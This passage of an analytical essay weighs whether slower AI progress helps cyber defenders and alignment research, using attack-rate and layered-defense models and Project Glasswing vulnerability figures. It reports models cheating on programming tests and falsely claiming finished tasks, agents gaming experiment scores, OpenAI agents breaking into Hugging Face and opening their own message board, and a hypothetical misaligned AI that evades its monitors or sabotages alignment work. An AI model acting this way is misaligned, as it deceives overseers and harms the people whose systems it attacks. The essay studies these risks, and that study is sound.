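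While a flaw stays open in this model, each attacker draws in others at one rate and leaves after using the flaw at another. The difference between the two rates is the growth rate of the crowd of attackers. Cosandal and colleagues find that the expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the spare repair rate. Otherwise the expected number is infinite, because a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers that they drive the average up without limit.

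They add that speeding up attack and defense in equal proportion can push a system over this threshold. This can happen only if some other rate doesn't rise in the same proportion, because multiplying every rate in the condition by the same number can't change which is larger. Suppose each attacker draws in three others a month and leaves at a rate of two a month, so the crowd grows at a rate of one, and defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5. If AI doubles recruitment and discovery but not the rate at which attackers leave, the crowd grows at a rate of four while discovery reaches only three. Halving the original rates of recruitment and discovery instead would make the crowd shrink by itself. In this example, slowing everything AI does equally helps defenders because attackers still leave at the same rate.

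*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) quadruples the rates of new flaws, attacks on them and repairs. The usual number of open flaws stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If flaws and attacks speed up but repairs don't, exploits rise to 13.23. That last number looks too low, because if 20 flaws arrive and at most 2.5 are repaired, at least 17.5 have to end in an exploit. Correcting it would make the unequal case look even worse.

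Reversed, the fourfold result describes a symmetric slowdown. Each flaw is as likely as before to end in an exploit, but there are only a quarter as many exploits a year. A country that needs ten years to train engineers or pass a law therefore suffers fewer attacks during those years. A country waiting for the next generation of defensive software suffers the same total number of attacks, because it waits four times as long.

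Some steps may not speed up at all. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a summary of work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers a world in which AI writes both attacks and repairs instantly. A hundred days after a flaw became public, 30% more computers would be exposed than at the same point today, because their owners would still be slow to install the repairs. A bottleneck that slowed the writing of both attacks and repairs would reduce this exposure.

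### Twenty layers

All these models count flaws. An intruder who has found one usually still has to get past passwords, internal firewalls and people watching for odd behavior. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a defense in which no single layer has to hold. Each layer only delays the intruder, and during the delay defenders may notice him and throw him out. If they detect intruders at a constant rate λ, and getting past a layer takes a time τ, then one attack passes *n* layers undetected with probability

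e^(−λτ*n*)

The product λτ compares the two speeds. If defenders need a day on average to notice an intruder, and he needs a day for each layer, λτ is 1 and he gets through any one layer unseen 37% of the time. With *N* independent tries, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − e^(−λτ*n*))^*N*

In a hypothetical network with 20 layers, λτ = 1 and ten million tries a year, each try has about a two-in-a-billion chance of success, so the chance of a breach within the year is about 2%. The next table shows how slowdowns change that chance, on the simple assumption that the number of tries falls in proportion to the speed of attack.

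| What slows by half | λτ | Tries a year | Chance of a breach in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 million | about 2% |
| Attack and detection | 1 | 5 million | about 1% |
| Detection only | 0.5 | 10 million | almost certain |
| Attack only | 2 | 5 million | about 2 in 100 billion |

If both sides slow to half speed, the yearly risk halves because there are half as many tries, but the risk over two years is the same 2% as over one year at full speed. Unequal slowdowns change the outcome much more, because the speeds enter through an exponent and twenty layers multiply any change in that exponent by twenty.

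By the same arithmetic, at λτ = 1, slowing both sides threefold reduces the yearly risk about as much as adding one layer, and 14 more layers would offset a millionfold speedup on both sides. But if detection alone slows by half, defenders need 40 layers to bring the risk back to its earlier level. Lohn presents the small number of extra layers needed as good news for defenders facing enormous numbers of AI attackers. That is true if detection keeps pace with attack.

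Lohn makes a mistake in converting speed to the number of tries. The number of tries an attacker can fit into a year depends on how long each one lasts, and so on how many layers the attacker takes on before defenders catch him. An attacker who passes each layer with probability *q* takes on 1/(1 − *q*) layers on average. Here *q* is e^(−λτ), so the average is 1/(1 − e^(−λτ)), but Lohn writes 1/e^(−λτ). At λτ = 1, the correct average is 1.6 layers and Lohn's is 2.7. When detection is half as fast, intruders last longer and the correct average rises to 2.5, but Lohn's falls to 1.6. The revised version, Lohn (2026), has the same equation.

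The mistake cancels out when both sides slow equally, because λτ doesn't change. When only one side slows, the mistake changes the number of tries. If detection slows by half, the correct formula gives 6.2 million tries a year instead of ten million, and a breach is still almost certain. If attack slows by half, it gives 6.8 million tries instead of five million, and the risk is about 3 in 100 billion instead of 2 in 100 billion. The conclusions still hold because the exponent affects the risk much more than the number of tries does.

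### Layers that fail together

The assumption that the layers are independent is much more fragile. Suppose one try in a million turns up an administrator's password that opens every layer at once. An attacker making ten million tries a year would find about ten such passwords, so a breach is almost certain however good the detection is. Halving the speed of both attack and detection still leaves about five passwords a year and a 99% chance of a breach, and halving detection speed alone makes no difference. The 2% in the example is meaningful only if such shortcuts are rarer than about one in a billion tries.

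Attacker skill can also make the layers more likely to fail together. If 1% of the tries come from attackers skilled enough to halve the detection rate at every layer, those 100,000 tries alone can be expected to cause four or five breaches, and the yearly risk of a breach rises from 2% to 99%. A misaligned AI that had learned how its monitors work, perhaps because it helped build them, would be this kind of attacker.

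The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, which favors the attacker. Lohn points out that today's mass attacks mostly consist of identical copies, so if one fails, they usually all fail. Ten million identical tries therefore count as one, which in the example has a two-in-a-billion chance of success. Lohn worries that AI could make each try different.

Attackers might also learn. In the most extreme case Lohn considers, each layer stops the attacker once and never again, so the attacker gets through 20 layers in 40 attempts. If the attempts were independent, with λτ = 1, the attacker would need nearly 500 million on average. The defender must then hope to catch the attacker during those 40 attempts. In a milder example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders notice 5% of attempts. The chance that anyone gets through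 is just under 5%. Doubling any one of the number of defenses, the attempts each one takes or the detection rate would reduce that chance to something on the order of one in a hundred million.

In this version, defenders have a fixed chance of noticing each attempt, however long it takes. A slowdown therefore changes how many campaigns fit into a year but not the chance that any one of them succeeds. This assumption fits an automatic alarm better than an analyst who reads yesterday's logs. If there are too few analysts to keep up with the logs, success again depends on whether the attacker finishes before being noticed.

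Lohn assumes here that attackers don't tell each other much, because defenders might be listening. Copies of one AI system might be less cautious, as the OpenAI agents were when they set up their own message board during the 2026 tests. Lohn also assumes that defenders repair every broken layer once they have caught an intruder. Few of the companies that Murphy and Stone describe would do so, and few have 20 layers. With five layers and λτ = 1, about one try in 150 succeeds, so attackers would almost certainly get through whether they made ten million tries a year or five million. Lohn has since sounded less hopeful, warning in an op-ed that layered defense could break down against attackers who adapt and operate on a large scale, according to the summary in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

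The most encouraging entry in the table, 2 in 100 billion when only the attack slows, depends on the detection rate staying constant. Real intruders often work slowly on purpose, because hurried activity sets off alarms. An intruder who takes twice as long but halves the hourly detection rate keeps λτ at 1, so the chance of success on a single try doesn't change. A shortage of chips might have the same effect if the attacker waits between steps and leaves no traces while waiting.

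Many steps also have speeds that AI can't change much. Lohn mentions that a fraudulent email works only when somebody opens it, that stolen files travel no faster than the network allows, and that a hard drive takes as long to encrypt for an AI as for a person. Defenders can add delays of their own by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how fast data leaves their network, or locking an account after a few wrong passwords. If such measures doubled the time an intruder needed at every layer, and the intruder stayed as noticeable as before, they would produce the result in the last row of the table without any bottleneck. Legitimate users would face the same delays.

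## Whether alignment research is slowed as much as capability research

Repairs, firewalls and detection limit what a misaligned AI can do once it exists, while alignment researchers try to keep developers from building one. Many alignment researchers work at the same companies as capability researchers, who make AI more powerful, and both groups use the same chips and get help from the same AI systems. But the two kinds of research need these inputs in different proportions, so a shortage of one input can slow one kind more than the other and change which finishes first.

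### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI systems help researchers build still better ones. In the safety loop, people use the systems they can already handle safely to get better at making AI safe, judging how dangerous a system is, and holding development back. They can then handle more capable systems, which help with the next round. Disaster threatens if the capability loop carries AI beyond the limit of what people can handle. The safety loop can prevent this by raising that limit fast enough or by helping people restrain the capability loop.

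A commenter objected that the two levels are far from independent, since much of the same work changes both. Carlsmith agreed that they aren't independent but still found it natural to track them separately.

He also points out that holding AI capability back would stall the safety feedback loop, because safety research would get no better AI labor either. A bottleneck would have the same effect. How much it would slow alignment research depends on how useful AI already is when the bottleneck begins.

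Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a stage at which AI can transform safety work but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Slowing progress during that stage would prolong it, so researchers could do years of AI-assisted work in relative safety. If progress slowed earlier, they would have to do most of the work themselves, and if it slowed later, they would depend on systems capable of taking over. Carlsmith isn't sure the stage will exist, because AI may become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. In that case, slowing progress couldn't create the stage.

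Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, reject the safety loop altogether. They argued in 2024 that developers have to achieve alignment before they can safely use AI to help with it. If they are right, a shortage of AI labor slows capability research a great deal but hardly slows alignment research.

### When AI labor is scarce

The same reasoning applies less strongly if AI helps with alignment research but helps more with capability research. Suppose that, at human speed, ten years of capability work remain before AI becomes dangerous, and six years of alignment work remain before people can make such AI safe. Suppose also that AI can do 90% of the capability work but only 60% of the alignment work.

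| | Capability research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Work left, at human speed | 10 years | 6 years |
| Time needed if AI does its share instantly | 1 year | 2.4 years |
| Time needed if AI does its share twice as fast as people | 5.5 years | 4.2 years |

With unlimited AI labor, alignment research finishes more than a year after capability research. If AI labor is so scarce that AI is only twice as fast as people, alignment research finishes more than a year before it. A bottleneck that tripled the time both took would not help, because capability research would still finish first, in three years compared with 7.2 for alignment research.

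The gain comes from AI being able to do 90% of capability work but only 60% of alignment work. If it could do 90% of both, alignment research would finish first whether AI labor was scarce or plentiful. If 15 years of alignment work remained instead of six, and AI could still do 60% of it, alignment research would finish too late in both cases.

For the tasks that AI can do, though, a shortage of AI workers may slow alignment research more than capability research, because alignment has so few people that good ideas go untested. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

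### How people check the work

How much of the research AI can do depends largely on whether people can tell good research from bad. If so, they can train AI on their judgments, or at least keep adjusting it until the results improve. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that research is easiest to judge when there is a number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. Capability researchers have many such numbers, while alignment researchers have some, such as how often a model flatters its users.

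Experimental work that can't be scored with a single number is harder to check, but researchers can still test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like this, and about as easy to check as biology or physics. He worries most about conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing. This includes working out how AI might go wrong, choosing a strategy, and deciding whether many pieces of evidence add up to a safe system. People have a poor record of settling such questions. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith cites, complained that effective altruists spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano.

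Carlsmith is nevertheless cautiously optimistic. He thinks experimental work may be enough to produce AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. That AI could then run large numbers of experiments on ways of checking conceptual work. Poor checks also hamper capability research, for instance when AI cheats on programming tests, so companies have commercial reasons to improve them. But the improvements might come too late for alignment. Alignment is also a young field with few examples to train on, and companies may not put enough effort into adapting AI to it.

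Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute are more worried in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They point out that a capability researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and try again, but an alignment researcher can't safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. The alignment researcher has to test something else, such as the model's honesty in an artificial situation, and judge how far the result applies to the real one.

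In most sciences, later experiments expose bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and later work corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on later correction, because an overoptimistic judgment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

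AI could make such mistakes harder to find even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. When people train AI to produce research they approve of, the errors that remain are the ones they don't notice. Current models already misreport their work. According to figures Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

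AI researchers that share the same training may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten AI-written studies find no hidden goals in a system, and each study would miss such goals half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss them is about 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them miss such goals, that chance rises to about 10%.

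In this example, a shortage of AI labor that halved the number of studies would raise the chance of missing the goals only from 10% to 13%. Losing the one person who might have noticed the false assumption could matter more. A shortage of human judgment therefore hurts alignment research more than capability research, where a benchmark often shows when someone has judged badly. But slower AI progress doesn't make people's judgment worse, and it lets them get more done before the next system arrives, as it does with other human-paced defenses.

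### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether models could speed up alignment research as they were speeding up the development of their successors. The most detailed evidence of how much alignment research AI can do today comes from an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents ten familiar failures to fix, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

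Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure, using a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It then received a score and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behavior that the method closed. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

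For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20%.

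The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never learned how to improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

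In another test, a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on a set of behavioral audits to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is a small example of Carlsmith's safety loop, in which one system helps make a more capable one safe. But the audits covered only those ten failures, so the 65% score is only weak evidence of the model's overall alignment.

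All these results concern failures that somebody already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues first called their work *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized". They warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. Other failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. In 48 hours, an agent that trains a model in half an hour can try up to 96 methods if scoring takes no time, but only one if each method needs a two-day test.

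With enough chips, more agents could run more of these tests at once, but they would still have to wait two days for the result of one test before using it to design the next. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, a shortage of time for sequential experiments would hurt alignment more. This could change as capability researchers turn to longer tasks. Carlsmith gives the example of a business strategy, where it may take years to learn whether the strategy makes money.

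The experiment also shows that AI can produce methods faster than people can review them. The agents produced 1,601 methods, which would take one person more than six years to examine at a rate of one per working day. AI monitors and reviewers found cheating in 39 cases, none of which became a reported result. Most involved agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

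### Whether labor can replace compute

Agents can think of experiments faster than a limited supply of chips can run them. Whether that stops progress depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce compute with more thought, for example by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula from economics:

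research effort = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is compute for research, *L* is labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute replace each other. Suppose labor and compute have equal weight, and labor grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2.58, research effort grows about 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and no amount of extra labor could more than double it. If σ is zero, extra labor does not increase it at all.

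To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their main model gave a σ of 2.58, so labor could readily replace compute.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, which take more compute every year. Under this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor can't replace such experiments at all.

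We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They say this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

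They don't estimate σ for alignment research, but the same question arises there. If results from small models carry over to large ones, AI labor can make up for a shortage of compute. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only about 800 GPU-hours, or about a month on a single GPU, to train a small model with each of their 1,601 methods. Their success on models up to 4.7 times as large is encouraging, though the largest AI models are many more times the size of the small one.

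If the dangerous failures appear only in the largest models, alignment researchers need large experiments too, and extra agents can't replace those experiments. Carlsmith, for example, considers the possibility that ordinary pretraining produces models that secretly plan to gain power. Researchers might then have to try many other ways of pretraining, and would soon need enormous amounts of compute.

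AI labor also needs chips, so a company short of them may be unable to replace missing experiments with more AI workers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI labor as a substitute for human labor, but leaves for later research how a company should divide its chips among AI workers, experiments and training. Without an answer, we can't say how much alignment or capability research a chip shortage would stop.

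### Does a chip shortage favor safety?

The best argument that alignment research is slowed less is that people can think about alignment without any chips. Some ideas depend on earlier ones, so adding people doesn't always produce them sooner, but a longer wait for the next model gives the same people more time to think. If AI can do conceptual work, it may even have an advantage there, as Carlsmith notes, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments. It would still need chips to run on. More time to think also helps only if people get closer to the truth, and the long argument between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's supporters gives some reason to doubt that they would.

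Suppose a third of alignment research is conceptual, a third uses small models and a third uses the largest ones. If a chip shortage halves only the work on the largest models, alignment research falls by a sixth, while capability research falls by half if it depends entirely on large experiments. This difference would favor safety unless people need results from all three kinds of alignment research before they can trust a system. In that case, alignment also slows by half, because its progress is limited by the slowest of the three.

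Much current safety work does require access to the most capable models, as critics can point out, but studying a finished model usually takes far less compute than training it. An outside researcher may have plenty of chips and still be unable to examine a model that its developer keeps private. The early version of Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 worked on was Anthropic's own. For outside researchers, the developer's permission matters more than having more chips.

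A chip shortage would also delay the next generation of models, giving researchers longer to study the current one. But as Amodei argued about a pause in 2023, extra time helps little if the current models are too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Researchers may not learn enough even from today's models. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test their methods only on AI that is weaker than people, and that the methods may not work on stronger AI.

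Companies also decide how to divide a compute shortage between alignment and capability research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, gives five to alignment research, and then loses two to a shortage. If it takes both from alignment, that research loses 40% of its compute and capability research loses none. Carlsmith lists inadequate investment among the practical reasons why AI might fail to help safety enough. A shortage could worsen this underinvestment, even if alignment research needed few chips.

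### Enough help, or help that nobody can check

The strongest argument that AI will help alignment enough is the amount of labor it could supply. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. If it gave 5% of that labor to alignment, the equivalent of a million researchers would be working on it. Even if AI were only a fifth as useful for alignment as for capability, they would do the work of 200,000 fully useful researchers. They could work on measurable problems first, then use what they learned to make other problems measurable. The amount of alignment labor would also grow whenever the capability loop produced better or cheaper AI.

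The strongest argument on the other side is that a million researchers don't help much if nobody can tell when they are wrong. Capability researchers need only find something that works, and can often confirm it with a benchmark, while alignment researchers have to be confident that there are no serious failures, including ones nobody has thought of. If people can't check the work, more of it may increase their confidence more than their safety. An AI that secretly wanted power would also have a reason to do good work on capability and poor work on alignment, a danger Carlsmith calls differential sabotage.

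Chen and colleagues' results support the optimists for failures that people can measure, but the pessimists can accept those results and keep their main argument. The two sides still disagree about how much of the necessary alignment work people can learn to measure before AI becomes dangerous. If people can learn to measure nearly all of it, a shortage of AI labor will slow alignment and capability research about equally. If they can learn to measure only some of it, the shortage will slow capability research more, which will help defenders provided the remaining alignment work is small enough for people to finish.

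But some causes of a slowdown make both kinds of research harder. If capability research is slow because small experiments are a poor guide to large models, alignment researchers will have the same trouble. Suppose this makes both kinds of work in the earlier example take two and a half times as long, so that 25 years of capability work and 15 years of alignment work remain at human speed. With unlimited AI labor, AI becomes dangerous after two and a half years instead of one, and alignment research finishes after six years, which is still too late.

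## Software security: finding flaws and repairing them

Software offers the most direct evidence of whether repair keeps up with attack, because people already use AI for both and count some of the results. In the flaw-finding models, growth on both sides eventually favored defenders only if they repaired more than half of the flaws they found before attackers could use them. In 2026, AI found flaws far faster than people repaired them.

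### From discovery to installation

A flaw stays dangerous until people have found it, confirmed it, written a fix, released the fix in an update, and installed the update on every affected computer. AI has sped up discovery most. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox's code, the model found fifty more ways to crash the browser while people validated and submitted the first flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then asked for all the findings in bulk. It received 112 reports and fixed most of the problems in its next release.

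Verification is slower because a crash isn't always a security flaw, and a real flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analyzed 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

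AI can also draft repairs. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic attaches a draft to its report when its tools can produce one, but the maintainer still has to make sure that the change doesn't break anything else. Even large companies get this wrong. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) recounts that a Microsoft security update in April 2026 could send some Windows servers into a loop of restarts, and that Microsoft had to issue another update to stop it.

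Software makers are releasing repairs more often. Oracle has gone from quarterly to monthly security updates. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written repairs before its own engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. That saves time for customers willing to do the testing themselves. Others will wait for Canonical to finish, and a hospital may have to wait longer, until it can take a machine out of use for an hour.

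| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Reading code and testing it | Little apart from computing |
| Verification | Reproducing the problem, spotting duplicates | Expert judgment of whether an attacker could use it |
| Repair | Drafting the change | Review by a maintainer, who is often a volunteer |
| Release | Running automated tests | Testing on many kinds of machines, release schedules |
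| Installation | Ranking updates by urgency | Owners' own tests, downtime, machines that can't update |

Slower AI progress would hold back discovery most, because the later steps depend more on people. Maintainers would then receive fewer new reports, but they would still have to repair every flaw AI has already found.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and held it back from general release because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave early access to organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. It began with launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations. In June it extended access to about 150 more (*Expanding Project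 Glasswing*, 2026).

After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, but now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and repair them.

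Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happened to the findings. On November 2, it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
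| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had thus repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of the candidates. Neither number fairly measures the repair rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so some candidates are mistakes. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder makes a flaw public.

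Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the results are worse than they look. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by his November count, only 217 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger were repaired flaws, while 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, but the number marked as repaired had risen by only 15. Garrity had already noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the ledger showed 202 repairs while the running count showed 421.

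Repair is falling behind even by the more favorable count. Between Garrity's September post and November 2, the number of repairs on that count rose by 208, from 421 to 629, while the number of candidate flaws rose by 11,813, or about 57 for every new repair. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. It has since released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves, which shifts some of the review to them.

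The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because AI tends to exaggerate how serious the flaws are. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, now plans to release repairs more often instead of saving them up, because other researchers have independently found security bugs that AI tools had already identified. This overlap helps defenders if they repair flaws promptly, but it also means that a flaw awaiting repair may not stay secret.

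Repair goes much faster when an organization owns the code and pays people to maintain it. Anthropic reports that customers used Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of its Claude Security service. These repairs probably took less time because the customers were fixing their own software. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Open-source maintainers have fewer people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In March, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers check and repair the large number of reported flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. So at least part of the delay comes from low spending on maintenance, which could change without affecting the pace of AI progress.

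### How long flaws stay open

Once a program's maker releases a repair, attackers can use it to attack users who have not yet installed it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare the new version with the old one, and the difference often points to the flaw. This comparison used to be slow, skilled work. In November 2026 Google reported that it had found an AI system doing it around the clock and attacking websites that had not yet updated, with no person approving the attacks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that Google had never before seen attackers automate both the search for flaws and the attacks without a human involved.

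Owners usually take weeks or months to install repairs. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using. Those data date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations and found a median of 43 days for 2025, up from 32 the year before. According to CyberScoop, the organizations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that a US government list identifies as used by attackers, down from 38%.

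Some organizations are repairing flaws faster. Among customers of the security-testing company Synack, the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). But companies that pay for security testing are probably better than most at repairing flaws.

It is harder to say how soon attackers strike, because the answer depends on which flaws are counted. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Rapid7's figure for the third quarter of 2026. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) examined 1,656 flaws on the US government's list and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed use in an attack. Use was confirmed within the first week for only 23% of the flaws, and after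 more than a year for 47%.

Heaton's figures make attackers look slower than they are, because the government began its list only in late 2021 and added many older flaws afterwards. They are still a useful warning against thinking only about new flaws. A company that installs every new update within a day remains exposed if it has forgotten a server last updated in 2022.

Installing updates quickly can't prevent attacks that happen before a repair comes out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that, of the flaws first seen in attacks in 2025, attackers were using 29% on or before the day of disclosure, up from 24% in 2024. In one 2026 case, suspected Chinese spies used a flaw in VMware's software for more than two months before the maker released a repair.

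Attackers use far fewer flaws than people find. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws that researchers publicly listed in 2026 up to mid-November, about 200, or one in 475, were on the government's list of flaws known to be in use. Only one of the nearly 1,100 that Microsoft repaired in November was known to be in use. The list can't include attacks that nobody has noticed, but it gives defenders a sensible place to start. An organization that can repair 50 flaws a month can't keep up if it has to treat all 95,000 alike, but it may manage if it can tell which few hundred matter.

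### Simulated networks and a real break-in

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a newer version completed 6 of 10 in May. According to Anthropic, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks.

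Ten runs are too few to show how much the newer version had improved. If both versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But even the lower rate would matter to a defender, because an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can make three independent attempts has a 66% chance of getting through at least once.

The simulated networks had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the AI was not penalized for setting off alarms. This amounts to a detection rate of zero in the layered-defense model. The tests therefore show that an AI can get past a series of obstacles, but not whether it could do so before somebody noticed. The simulation may be quite realistic for a company where nobody is watching the alarms.

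People were watching at Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, so it detected and announced the attack within five days of its start. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. That was four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack ended.

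Slower AI progress would not have slowed those agents, because they already existed, but it could have given both companies more time to prepare before such systems arrived. The agents were also easier to identify than will often be the case, because OpenAI could examine its own tests and was willing to say what it found. By contrast, Google has not said who ran the system that attacked websites autonomously.

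### Which advantages depend on the pace of AI

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn lists nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in computer networks and nine that attackers do. He concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so there is no single answer to which side it helps. Sorting the eighteen arguments by whether slower AI progress would change them takes some guesswork, and a few could go in a different row.

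| Effect of slower AI progress | Advantages of defenders | Advantages of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes them directly | Attack takes time; defenders outnumber attackers; attackers must get through every defense | Defenders have more bureaucracy; defenses must work reliably; targets are easy to find |
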